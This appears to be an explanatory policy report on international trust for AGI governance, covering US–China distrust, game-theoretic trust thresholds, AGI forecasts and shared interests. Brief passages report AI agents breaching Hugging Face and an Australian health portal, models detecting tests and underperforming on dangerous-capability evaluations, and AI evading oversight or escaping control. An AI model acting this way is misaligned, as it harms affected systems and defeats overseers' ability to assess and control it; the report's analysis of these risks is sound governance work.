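# Building International Trust for AGI Governance and Identifying Shared Human Values

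## Why AGI governance needs trust between rivals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions differ, and so do opinions on whether such a system exists yet. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* defines AGI more loosely, as AI that could match or exceed human performance across most cognitive domains. This difference would matter in a treaty, because two governments that had signed a limit on AGI could disagree in good faith about whether anyone had reached it.

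Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The US government now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI in general, so an American official who says SI may mean products already on sale. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Compute means the chips and computing time that developers need to train and run models.

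The dangers of AGI extend beyond the country that builds it. The Millennium Project notes that an AGI deployed by one actor could affect everyone through financial markets, the information people rely on, or the balance of military deterrence. One danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Weaker systems have already crossed borders without permission. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, in 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the American platform Hugging Face, and the Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. Theft can also spread the dangers, since a rival who copies a finished model gets them along with its abilities.

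A government therefore cannot make its people safe by restraining only its own developers. If it holds back and a rival does not, it may lose its lead and still face the danger. It has reason to hold back only if it expects the rival to do the same. Trust, in this sense, is one party's estimate of the probability that another will cooperate if the first does.

A trust mechanism is any arrangement that gives each party grounded confidence that others will return its restraint, such as a hotline, a right of inspection, or a series of small concessions that each side makes in turn. A friendly summit can raise confidence even if neither side learns anything about what the other's laboratories are doing, and a side that relaxes as a result is worse off than before. To provide grounds for trust, a mechanism must make it possible to distinguish a cheating party from an honest one.

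### Four relations of trust

Governments would sign an AGI agreement, but private companies train most of the models, and most countries have no frontier developer. An agreement would therefore need trust between rival governments, between a government and its own developers, between competing developers, and between the few leading states and everyone else.

Rival governments tend to see each other's caution as a competitive move. President Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China, and his adviser David Sacks said of any Chinese commitment that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back the country's technological rise (The Korea Times, *The art of not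 making an AI safety deal with China*, 2026). Such distrust could undo an agreement even if both governments would prefer to keep it. If they signed a cap on the size of training runs, Chinese officials who thought it was meant to preserve the American lead would have a motive to exceed it secretly, and American officials who expected this would have a motive to exceed it first.

A government also has to be able to give reliable information about its own developers. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and they plan a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report such incidents.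 Without one, an American company could keep quiet about an AI agent that had entered a Chinese network, and the US government would not know to warn China. The Chinese government might then find the intrusion itself and conclude that the US government had deliberately hidden it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that advises the United Nations, found that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models. It also found that, apart from some legally mandated disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers decide to share. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill", the panel wrote. The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Companies also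 need to trust governments, because a company will report an embarrassing failure more readily if it believes that officials will not leak its secrets or give them to a competitor.

Competing developers face the governments' problem on a smaller scale. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Two months later the outside evaluator METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, based partly on evidence from models the company had not released. This broke no promise, because the call did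 not commit anyone to a particular speed. But a competitor that had slowed down in response would have had reason to wonder whether anyone else had. If it sped up again, its government would be failing to deliver the restraint it had promised other countries, even if it had made that promise sincerely.

According to a United Nations count cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt, and a supplier can coerce them by withdrawing its computing services. If the United States and China agreed on limits between themselves, these countries might well see the agreement as a cartel protecting its lead in the name of safety.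 One such country could then offer land, electricity and a promise of no inspections to any developer that wanted to escape the rules.

### Intentions, competence and checks

People who say they trust or distrust a rival on AI can mean different things. Trust in intentions is the belief that the rival means to keep its word, and trust in competence is the belief that it is able to. Confidence based on checks comes from evidence that a party can examine without first judging the rival's character.

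Good intentions are not enough to make an unwritten promise reliable. In November 2026, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from their meeting contains the agreement. Both leaders may mean it, but neither has told the other which decisions it covers or how anyone would notice a breach.

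A rival's competence deserves more attention in AI than in most fields of arms control, because even the best developers cannot fully predict their own products. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. A government could sincerely order its companies to contain dangerous agents and still see one get out. Developers can also misjudge what they have built. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Honest people can disagree in this way, so a rival's reports may be sincere and still be wrong.

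Checks reduce the need for both kinds of trust. An opinion piece in The Korea Times argues that Washington and Beijing should aim for mutual visibility, with each side seeing enough of what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. The piece rejects trusting Beijing as a goal, and it also rejects a package deal. David Sacks objects that even mutual visibility is out of reach because China's compliance with an AI commitment would be impossible to verify, whereas Soviet compliance with nuclear agreements could be verified. Whether he is right is largely a technical question, and it matters more than whether China is sincere, because an agreement can survive a good deal of ill will if checks can work.

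The METR study shows both the value and the limits of an outside check. METR spent eleven weeks on the investigation and saw internal data that the public could not. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts because explaining the speed-up might give competitors "a roadmap", but he conceded that they make METR's work harder for others to check. Outsiders who accept the findings are therefore trusting METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from distorting the truth, but outsiders still have to take someone's word. For inspections between hostile governments, both sides would have to accept the inspector, and no organisation yet has that standing.

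Inspecting AI models poses a problem that inspecting missiles did not. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that models may detect when they are being tested and may underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, either on human instruction or on their own. An inspector could then report in good faith that a dangerous model is harmless.

### Who holds the computing power

Training frontier AI models takes a lot of compute, and a few countries hold most of it. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. These figures are based on where the machines are located, and their owners or users may be elsewhere. They also leave out clusters that outsiders haven't discovered, which are the kind that parties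 to an agreement would worry about.

An agreement without the United States or without China would not cover a large part of frontier AI. American participation matters most by the numbers, but China's 15% share of computing power understates its importance. By the same panel's count, Chinese institutions produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, about a third of the total, compared with 59 from American institutions and 13 from everywhere else. A deal that allotted influence by computing power alone would undervalue China, and Chinese negotiators would probably object.

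This concentration makes an agreement easier in some ways. Nine-tenths of the known capacity is on the territory of two governments, which have far less trust to repair between them than 190 governments would. They also have few companies to deal with, but the private sector produced 91% of the notable models, so governments cannot restrain development by instructing their own laboratories.

The leading AI states still depend on others for advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, which leads in chip design, each have at least 80% of the world market for their step. An agreement that tracked chips from the factory would need help from the authorities in these places. Some of them are middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier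 AI. Participation also has to widen because people anywhere can run and alter a model once its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The developer then loses almost all ability to prevent misuse, and a pact among those who train frontier models would do little about those who later download them.

### When AGI might arrive

Forecasters disagree about how much time there is for any of this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project research group, gives one of the shortest recent timelines (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI systems. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028,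 which is close to AGI as defined above. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving by the end of 2028.

METR's study of Anthropic did more than any other evidence to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. They infer from it that AI has raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Their most aggressive earlier model had given that figure a chance below 4%. They published quickly and say that their modelling may contain errors. The forecast also relies on evidence from one company over one year, much of which is not public.

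The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's definition is strict, requiring AI to surpass experts in the top tenth in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May 2026, half a year before METR's findings. The definition and the date of the survey therefore explain part of the gap of more than twenty years, though surely not all of it.

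Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. However, 18 months is a short test for a forecast that runs to 2050, and progress on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the well-known trend lines imply, and that the gap is growing. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail, so his evidence and METR's come largely from different companies.

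These forecasts don't justify planning for a single date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, and concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when events take longer. For trust between rivals, this favours steps that are useful within months and can support more durable arrangements later. A treaty that took ten years to negotiate might suit the 2050 forecast but would be useless under the earlier one.

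The tasks come in much the same order on either timetable. The parties first need to know how much trust an agreement requires, which depends on what each would lose if the other cheated. They can then look for interests they already share, and ask which values the agreement must rest on and whether people and governments hold them. Earlier agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons show what lasts, and the multilateral agreements on AI so far show what governments have been willing to accept. Next, the parties can take first steps that test each other's intentions at little risk, then find ways to check compliance without exposing secrets, and finally set up an institution that can keep the agreement going and respond when somebody breaks it.

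## Working out how much trust an agreement needs

How much a government must trust its rival before holding back depends on how much it would lose if the rival raced, compared with what it would gain if both held back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to calculate this. Suppose two states must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Write *a* for a state's payoff if both hold back, *b* if it races while the other holds back, *c* if it holds back while the other races, and *d* if both race.

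### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The payoffs below are invented, and only their relative size matters. Each cell lists State 1's payoff first, then State 2's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 10, 10 | −10, 12 |
| State 1 races | 12, −10 | 0, 0 |

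State 1 does better by racing whatever State 2 does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if State 2 holds back, and 0 instead of −10 if State 2 races. State 2 faces the same choice, so both race and get 0, although both could have had 10 by holding back. Promises to hold back don't help, because a state would gain by racing even if it fully believed its rival's promise. The popular argument that "if we don't build it, they will" has this structure, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

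In a trust dilemma, a state that races while the other holds back gets a payoff of 6 instead of 12, perhaps because it would risk losing control of what it built. The other payoffs stay the same.

| Trust dilemma | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 10, 10 | −10, 6 |
| State 1 races | 6, −10 | 0, 0 |

In a trust dilemma, State 1 wants to do whatever State 2 does. Joint restraint is stable, since neither state gains by being the only one to abandon it, but a race is stable too. The outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do, which is why trust can help here but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

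### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability, in one state's estimate, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and racing is worth *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Holding back pays if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* ≥ *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

which rearranges to

*p*(*a* − *b*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*).

The difference *a* − *b* is what a state throws away by racing against a partner who keeps its word. The difference *d* − *c* is the extra harm it suffers if it holds back and the partner cheats. Provided that *a* exceeds *b* and *d* exceeds *c*, solving for *p* gives

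*p* ≥ (*d* − *c*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)).

In the trust dilemma above, *a* = 10, *b* = 6, *c* = −10 and *d* = 0, so the threshold is 10/14, or 0.71. A state that put the chance of cooperation at 50% would race, even though it would much prefer that nobody raced.

Now suppose that inspections or satellite pictures would expose cheating early enough for the honest state to resume its own work. Being cheated then does less harm, say *c* = −2, and the threshold falls to 2/6, or 0.33. The same doubtful state would now hold back, even though it trusts its rival no more than before, because it would lose less if the rival cheated.

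In the prisoner's dilemma, *a* − *b* is −2 and the formula gives a probability of 1.25, which is impossible. Raising *c* to −2 does not help, because a state certain that its partner would cooperate would still prefer the 12 from cheating to the 10 from cooperating. When *b* exceeds *a* and *c* is below *d*, the payoffs have to change. Penalties, or detection early enough to stop the cheat from getting far ahead, could lower *b*. Sharing the benefits of safe AI could raise *a*. If such measures lowered *b* from 12 to 6, the states would be in a trust dilemma, and their confidence in each other would begin to matter.

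### Would a winner rather have held back?

The case for calling the race a trust dilemma rests on the claim that *a* exceeds *b*, meaning that a state that could race without opposition would still prefer that nobody did. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, defend this claim using the premises of people who want the United States to race. One premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require its abilities to defeat nuclear deterrence and to arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. The other premise is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both premises should fear the race, but they do not argue that either premise is true.

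One reason is that a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might start a war by attacking data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. The racing state could avoid this if the rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no rival to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres are probably too large to conceal. The rival might also choose not to attack because it expected to win the race, but that implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

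Loss of control is another risk. A system that could overpower the armies of great powers could also destroy the state that made it. A sudden leap in ability would leave little time to develop controls, and a race would pull money and researchers away from that work. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue only that it becomes more likely and more severe if the racers' own premises are true.

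They argue that even a controlled superintelligence would threaten the winner's political system, because the few people who commanded it could overpower their own government. This may not deter every leader, since one who expected to be among those few might see it as a gain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that states would race only if they expected others to, and that far from perfect verification could be enough to prevent a race. Their illustrative payoffs support this. Read with the second player's payoff first, as their text requires, they give a state 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the other state will do the same is above a threshold of only 0.11.

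But another example in the same paper shows how demanding a trust dilemma can be. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it builds, even though it would prefer that nobody did. In terms of the threshold, it puts *p* at 0.8 but needs 0.9. Whether *a* exceeds *b* determines which game the states are playing, but the amount of trust they need could still be almost anything.

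Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a related case but are less confident about how states would react. Their three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They doubt that a state would readily launch a preventive war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail, and both leading AI states have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. War could also come through miscalculation, because states can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A state that was falling behind might also let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

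Their paper also gives evidence about *p*. They find little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. Its public statements do not suggest it, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States has even relaxed some controls on chip exports. This evidence cannot rule out a hidden programme, but it suggests that *p* may be higher than American advocates of racing assume. The paper also warns that China might start racing if it comes to believe a race is under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued earlier, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that racing makes opponents more likely to race. So a state that races because its *p* is low gives its rival a reason to lower its own *p*.

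Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms, and that the United States would use the lead for safety. They prefer that states share their safety research, since no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing such information makes the giver safer even if the recipient keeps racing, so it requires almost no trust.

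### How bad losing control would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two states to calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Each state either pauses or races. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, which both states would suffer, is measured on the same scale.

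The other variables are how far one state leads, how much of the prize the loser misses, and how uncertain the technology is. In one example, two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and uncertainty is fairly low (0.1 on the model's scale). Calculating the payoffs from their formulas and putting them into the threshold gives the trust each state would need.

| Cost of losing control (winning safely = 1) | Probability of restraint needed |
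|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | No level is enough |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| Above 8.9 | None |

Below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face the trust dilemma. Above 8.9, in what the paper calls Safe Harmony, each state pauses even if the other races, because it fears racing more than losing. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the trust dilemma runs from about 0.8 to 5.9, so a credible promise to share the benefits would make agreement easier to reach. Doubling the uncertainty moves the range to between 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can then count on winning by racing.

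A gap between the states makes the one behind less willing to pause. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both pause, it will pause if its rival does once the cost exceeds about 0.4, but the laggard will do the same only once the cost reaches about 2.8. With a larger lead, there is a range of costs in which the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it even if the leader is completely trustworthy. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion.

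The paper supports its claim that governments are moving towards restraint with open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern spread, but not that any government considers losing control 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and the paper concedes that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. It is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model also assumes that a pause removes the danger completely and that one state still wins in the end, which fits a slowdown until development is safe better than a lasting ban.

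### The state that doubts the danger

A government may believe that its engineers can control superintelligence, or that warnings about it are exaggerated. Is it then in a prisoner's dilemma after all? Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give an exact condition. The first country to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A cautious country has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *k* from accidents, misuse or war. Accelerating against a cautious rival then brings an expected gain, before that cost, of

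*G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if *G* exceeds *k*, and a coordination game with the same structure as the trust dilemma if *k* exceeds *G*. Putting this model's payoffs into the threshold formula shows that each country needs *p* to be at least *G*/*k*, the gain from a head start divided by the shared danger.

Suppose that first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Then *G* is 2. A government that puts the shared loss at 10 needs to be 20% sure that its rival will comply, and one that puts it at 4 needs to be 50% sure. If scientists persuade a government that the true figure is 1, even complete certainty that its rival will comply isn't enough.

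The objection is therefore sound, and the conclusion of *The Manhattan Trap* holds only for states that share the fears it describes. Katzke and Futerman can answer a government that does not expect a sudden leap in power. It has less to fear from defeat, so *G* shrinks along with *k*. Their answer is weaker for a government that expects the leap but trusts its engineers. That government could still provoke a war, because the danger depends on its rival's fears, but Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think that states might hesitate to attack. Even governments that fear losing control may not be deterred. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable, much as "Better dead than Red" expressed a preference for nuclear war over defeat.

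One state that doubts the danger is enough to start a race. If that state would race whatever its rival did, the rival should put *p* near zero and race too, however much it fears the result. Each government therefore needs to know what the other believes about the danger, as well as whether it keeps its promises. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list differing perceptions among the limits of their model. They expect the incentives to favour acceleration until coordination can be based on common knowledge of the risks. Root (2026), in a later RAND paper titled *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

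Some evidence suggests that people in a race do not respond to danger as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and gave larger immediate rewards but built up a risk of loss. Different groups faced a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, but the data did not support the expected difference between them. Players chose the unsafe option more often after an opponent had done so and when they were falling behind, although these findings come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. Participants also risked only their own losses, whereas a runaway superintelligence would threaten everyone, and governments may behave differently from participants in an experiment. Still, the result counts against assuming that stronger warnings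 alone will produce restraint.

Countries may be able to escape the prisoner's dilemma if they face the same choice repeatedly. In a second version of the RAND model, they choose each round whether to accelerate until AGI arrives, and they earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If one accelerates, the other can respond by accelerating permanently. That threat can keep both cautious even when a one-time choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and that ordinary returns are higher under joint caution than in a race. The second condition may not hold, because faster development also brings products to market sooner. The threat also weakens as AGI gets closer, because the race might end before a country can punish the other for cheating. Few rounds would remain under the AI Futures Project's short timelines.

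### When information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that some kinds of knowledge do harm, which qualifies the suggestion so far that states should learn more about each other. In their model, teams with different levels of skill compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take. Dropping precautions raises a team's chance of finishing first, but also the chance that the winning AI causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much each team would hate to see another succeed.

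Take two teams that regard a rival's success as no better than disaster, with skill ranging up to twice the advantage that a team could gain by dropping all precautions. The formulas give these results:

- If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.
- If each knows only its own skill, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak makes up for this by taking chances.
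- If both know everything, the risk is 42%. The stronger team always wins, but when it sees a rival close behind it cuts precautions until overtaking is no longer worth the rival's while.

Halving the enmity reduces the last figure to 23%, so better relations make the race safer even without an agreement. More information generally makes the race more dangerous, but when skill matters little and enmity is low, full knowledge is safer than each team knowing only about itself.

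This does not refute the argument for checks, because the teams in the model have no agreement to keep. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust when teams need to reach agreements. The teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are, whereas a party to an agreement mainly wants to know whether its rival is breaking the rules. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since an inspector who confirms that a laboratory is obeying a limit may also find out how good its models are. Inspectors could avoid most of the harm by reporting only whether a training run had stayed under an agreed cap. Also revealing how close the laboratory was to superintelligence could set off the sprint that both governments had signed the agreement to prevent.

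## Finding the interests that rival states share

A government needs little trust in its rival on issues where the rival would gain nothing by cheating. To find these issues, it has to know what each side wants. A shared interest is an outcome that each side wants, or wants to avoid, for its own reasons. For example, the United States and China can both want to keep terrorists from getting an AI model's help with a biological weapon, even if neither country cares about the other's people.

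### Sorting the aims of the United States and China

A negotiator can start by listing each government's stated aims, found in its laws, plans and speeches, and its revealed aims, found in what it pays for, permits and forbids. Where the two conflict, the revealed aims deserve more weight because acting on an aim requires giving something up, while giving a speech about humanity's common future does not. For example, US export controls are good evidence that the government wants to limit Chinese computing power, because it imposes them even though American chip companies lose sales.

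The next step is to sort the aims into common, compatible and opposed. Governments have a common aim if they want the same outcome, such as avoiding a nuclear launch by mistake. Their aims are compatible if they want different things and both can have them. For example, before talks planned for September 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV complained about American calls for China to restrict dangerous models, saying the United States should first investigate its own companies and have outsiders audit them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank Center for American Progress, treats this demand as a condition that the United States could largely meet. Aims are opposed if one side can succeed only at the other's expense, as when both want the stronger army. A broad topic such as "AI safety" has to be split up before it can be sorted,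 because two governments may agree about sharing warnings but disagree about slowing down.

The negotiator then asks whether cooperating would improve the rival's relative position. Cooperation could do this by teaching the rival something useful, by slowing the leader more than the follower, or by binding only the side that complies. Finally, the negotiator ranks the remaining issues by how little trust they need, and then by how much harm cooperation could prevent. The table applies this procedure to the United States and China, with the most promising issues first.

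| Issue | American aims | Chinese aims | How they relate | Would cooperation help the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | Humans decide on any launch | Humans decide on any launch | Common | Hardly, since neither side gives up a weapon |
| Accidental cyber escalation | Warning if a Chinese AI agent gets loose | Warning if an American AI agent gets loose | Common | A little, if a warning exposes a weakness |
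| Misuse by non-state groups | Keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | The same, while spreading Chinese open-weight models | Common, but in tension with open weights | A little for shared standards, more for shared weapons tests |
| Loss of control | Keep human control without slowing down alone | Keep human control without being held back | Common aim, opposed on who slows down | A little for research on control, possibly a lot for a slowdown |
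| Economic lead | Dominate the market and stop the copying of American models | Lead in AI and spread Chinese models worldwide | Mostly opposed, compatible on product standards | Yes, except on product standards |
| Chip access | Restrict advanced chips, with some licensed sales | End the restrictions | Opposed | Yes, because China would gain compute |
| Military advantage | Stay ahead | Catch up and overtake | Opposed | Yes |

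Nuclear command is the first shared interest because a government that keeps people in charge of its own weapons is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever its rival does. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi made a similar promise about military decisions in general. That promise requires more trust because a rival that breaks it can gain speed, which can win battles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries.

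The planned incident channel would deal with accidental cyber escalation. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the channel, which are nearly identical except that the American text refers to "SI" and the Chinese text to "AI". A warning about an escaped agent would help the threatened country defend itself. It would also protect the sender, because the other country would be less likely to mistake the accident for an attack.

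Loss of control ranks lower, although it may be the greatest danger, because the most direct remedy is to slow down, and that needs far more trust. Both governments say they want people to stay in control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed this among the aims of the dialogue before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026. At the meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that "AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But in September Bessent had ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Although both sides share the aim, neither will slow down first. That could reflect a trust dilemma, or it could mean that neither side takes the danger very seriously.

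### What the policy documents have in common

Official speeches on AI often address foreigners, which makes them a poor guide to priorities at home. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) therefore excludes international declarations and examines documents written for domestic audiences. In April 2024 the team collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two of these researchers then independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion.

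They found that documents from both countries overlapped strongly on two risks: unreliable systems and users who know too little about the systems they deal with. They also found agreement that AI can help with safety and that officials should consult companies and experts. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, testing, outside audits and the licensing or registration of models. It was weak on privacy, legal liability, disclosure of information and "input controls", which are restrictions on data or computing power.

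This is less encouraging for an agreement on AGI than for one on ordinary products. A cap on training compute would be an input control, and nobody could enforce it without some disclosure. The two countries' documents therefore had the least in common on the tools such a cap would need.

China and the United States also seem to agree less about dangerous capabilities when their documents are compared in detail. A Chinese committee included AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a draft safety standard, then removed them from a later draft. A Chinese think tank with links to the state tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it classed the subject as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. American documents focused more on how much a model adds to what a weapon-maker could already do. Documents from both countries mentioned AI that copies itself or evades human oversight,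 but American ones did so far more often. Both countries' documents stressed preventing the theft of model weights. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommend that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state groups, while technical bodies work separately on product standards.

The American half of the comparison is dated. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the most important of them, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, is no longer in force. The Chinese half leaves out speeches to foreign audiences, where officials have also voiced concern about human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes one from July 2023, when China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American group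 that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, chose the statements in its collection because they were hopeful, so they show that Chinese officials express such views but not how common those views are.

### What joint research would give away

Even when rival states share an aim, working together could help the other side. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates how far this would happen in four areas of safety research, as shown below. The areas are verification (checking claims about AI systems), protocols (agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents), infrastructure (including shared computers and software) and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

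| Area | Advances AI for everyone | Gives the rival a relative gain | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

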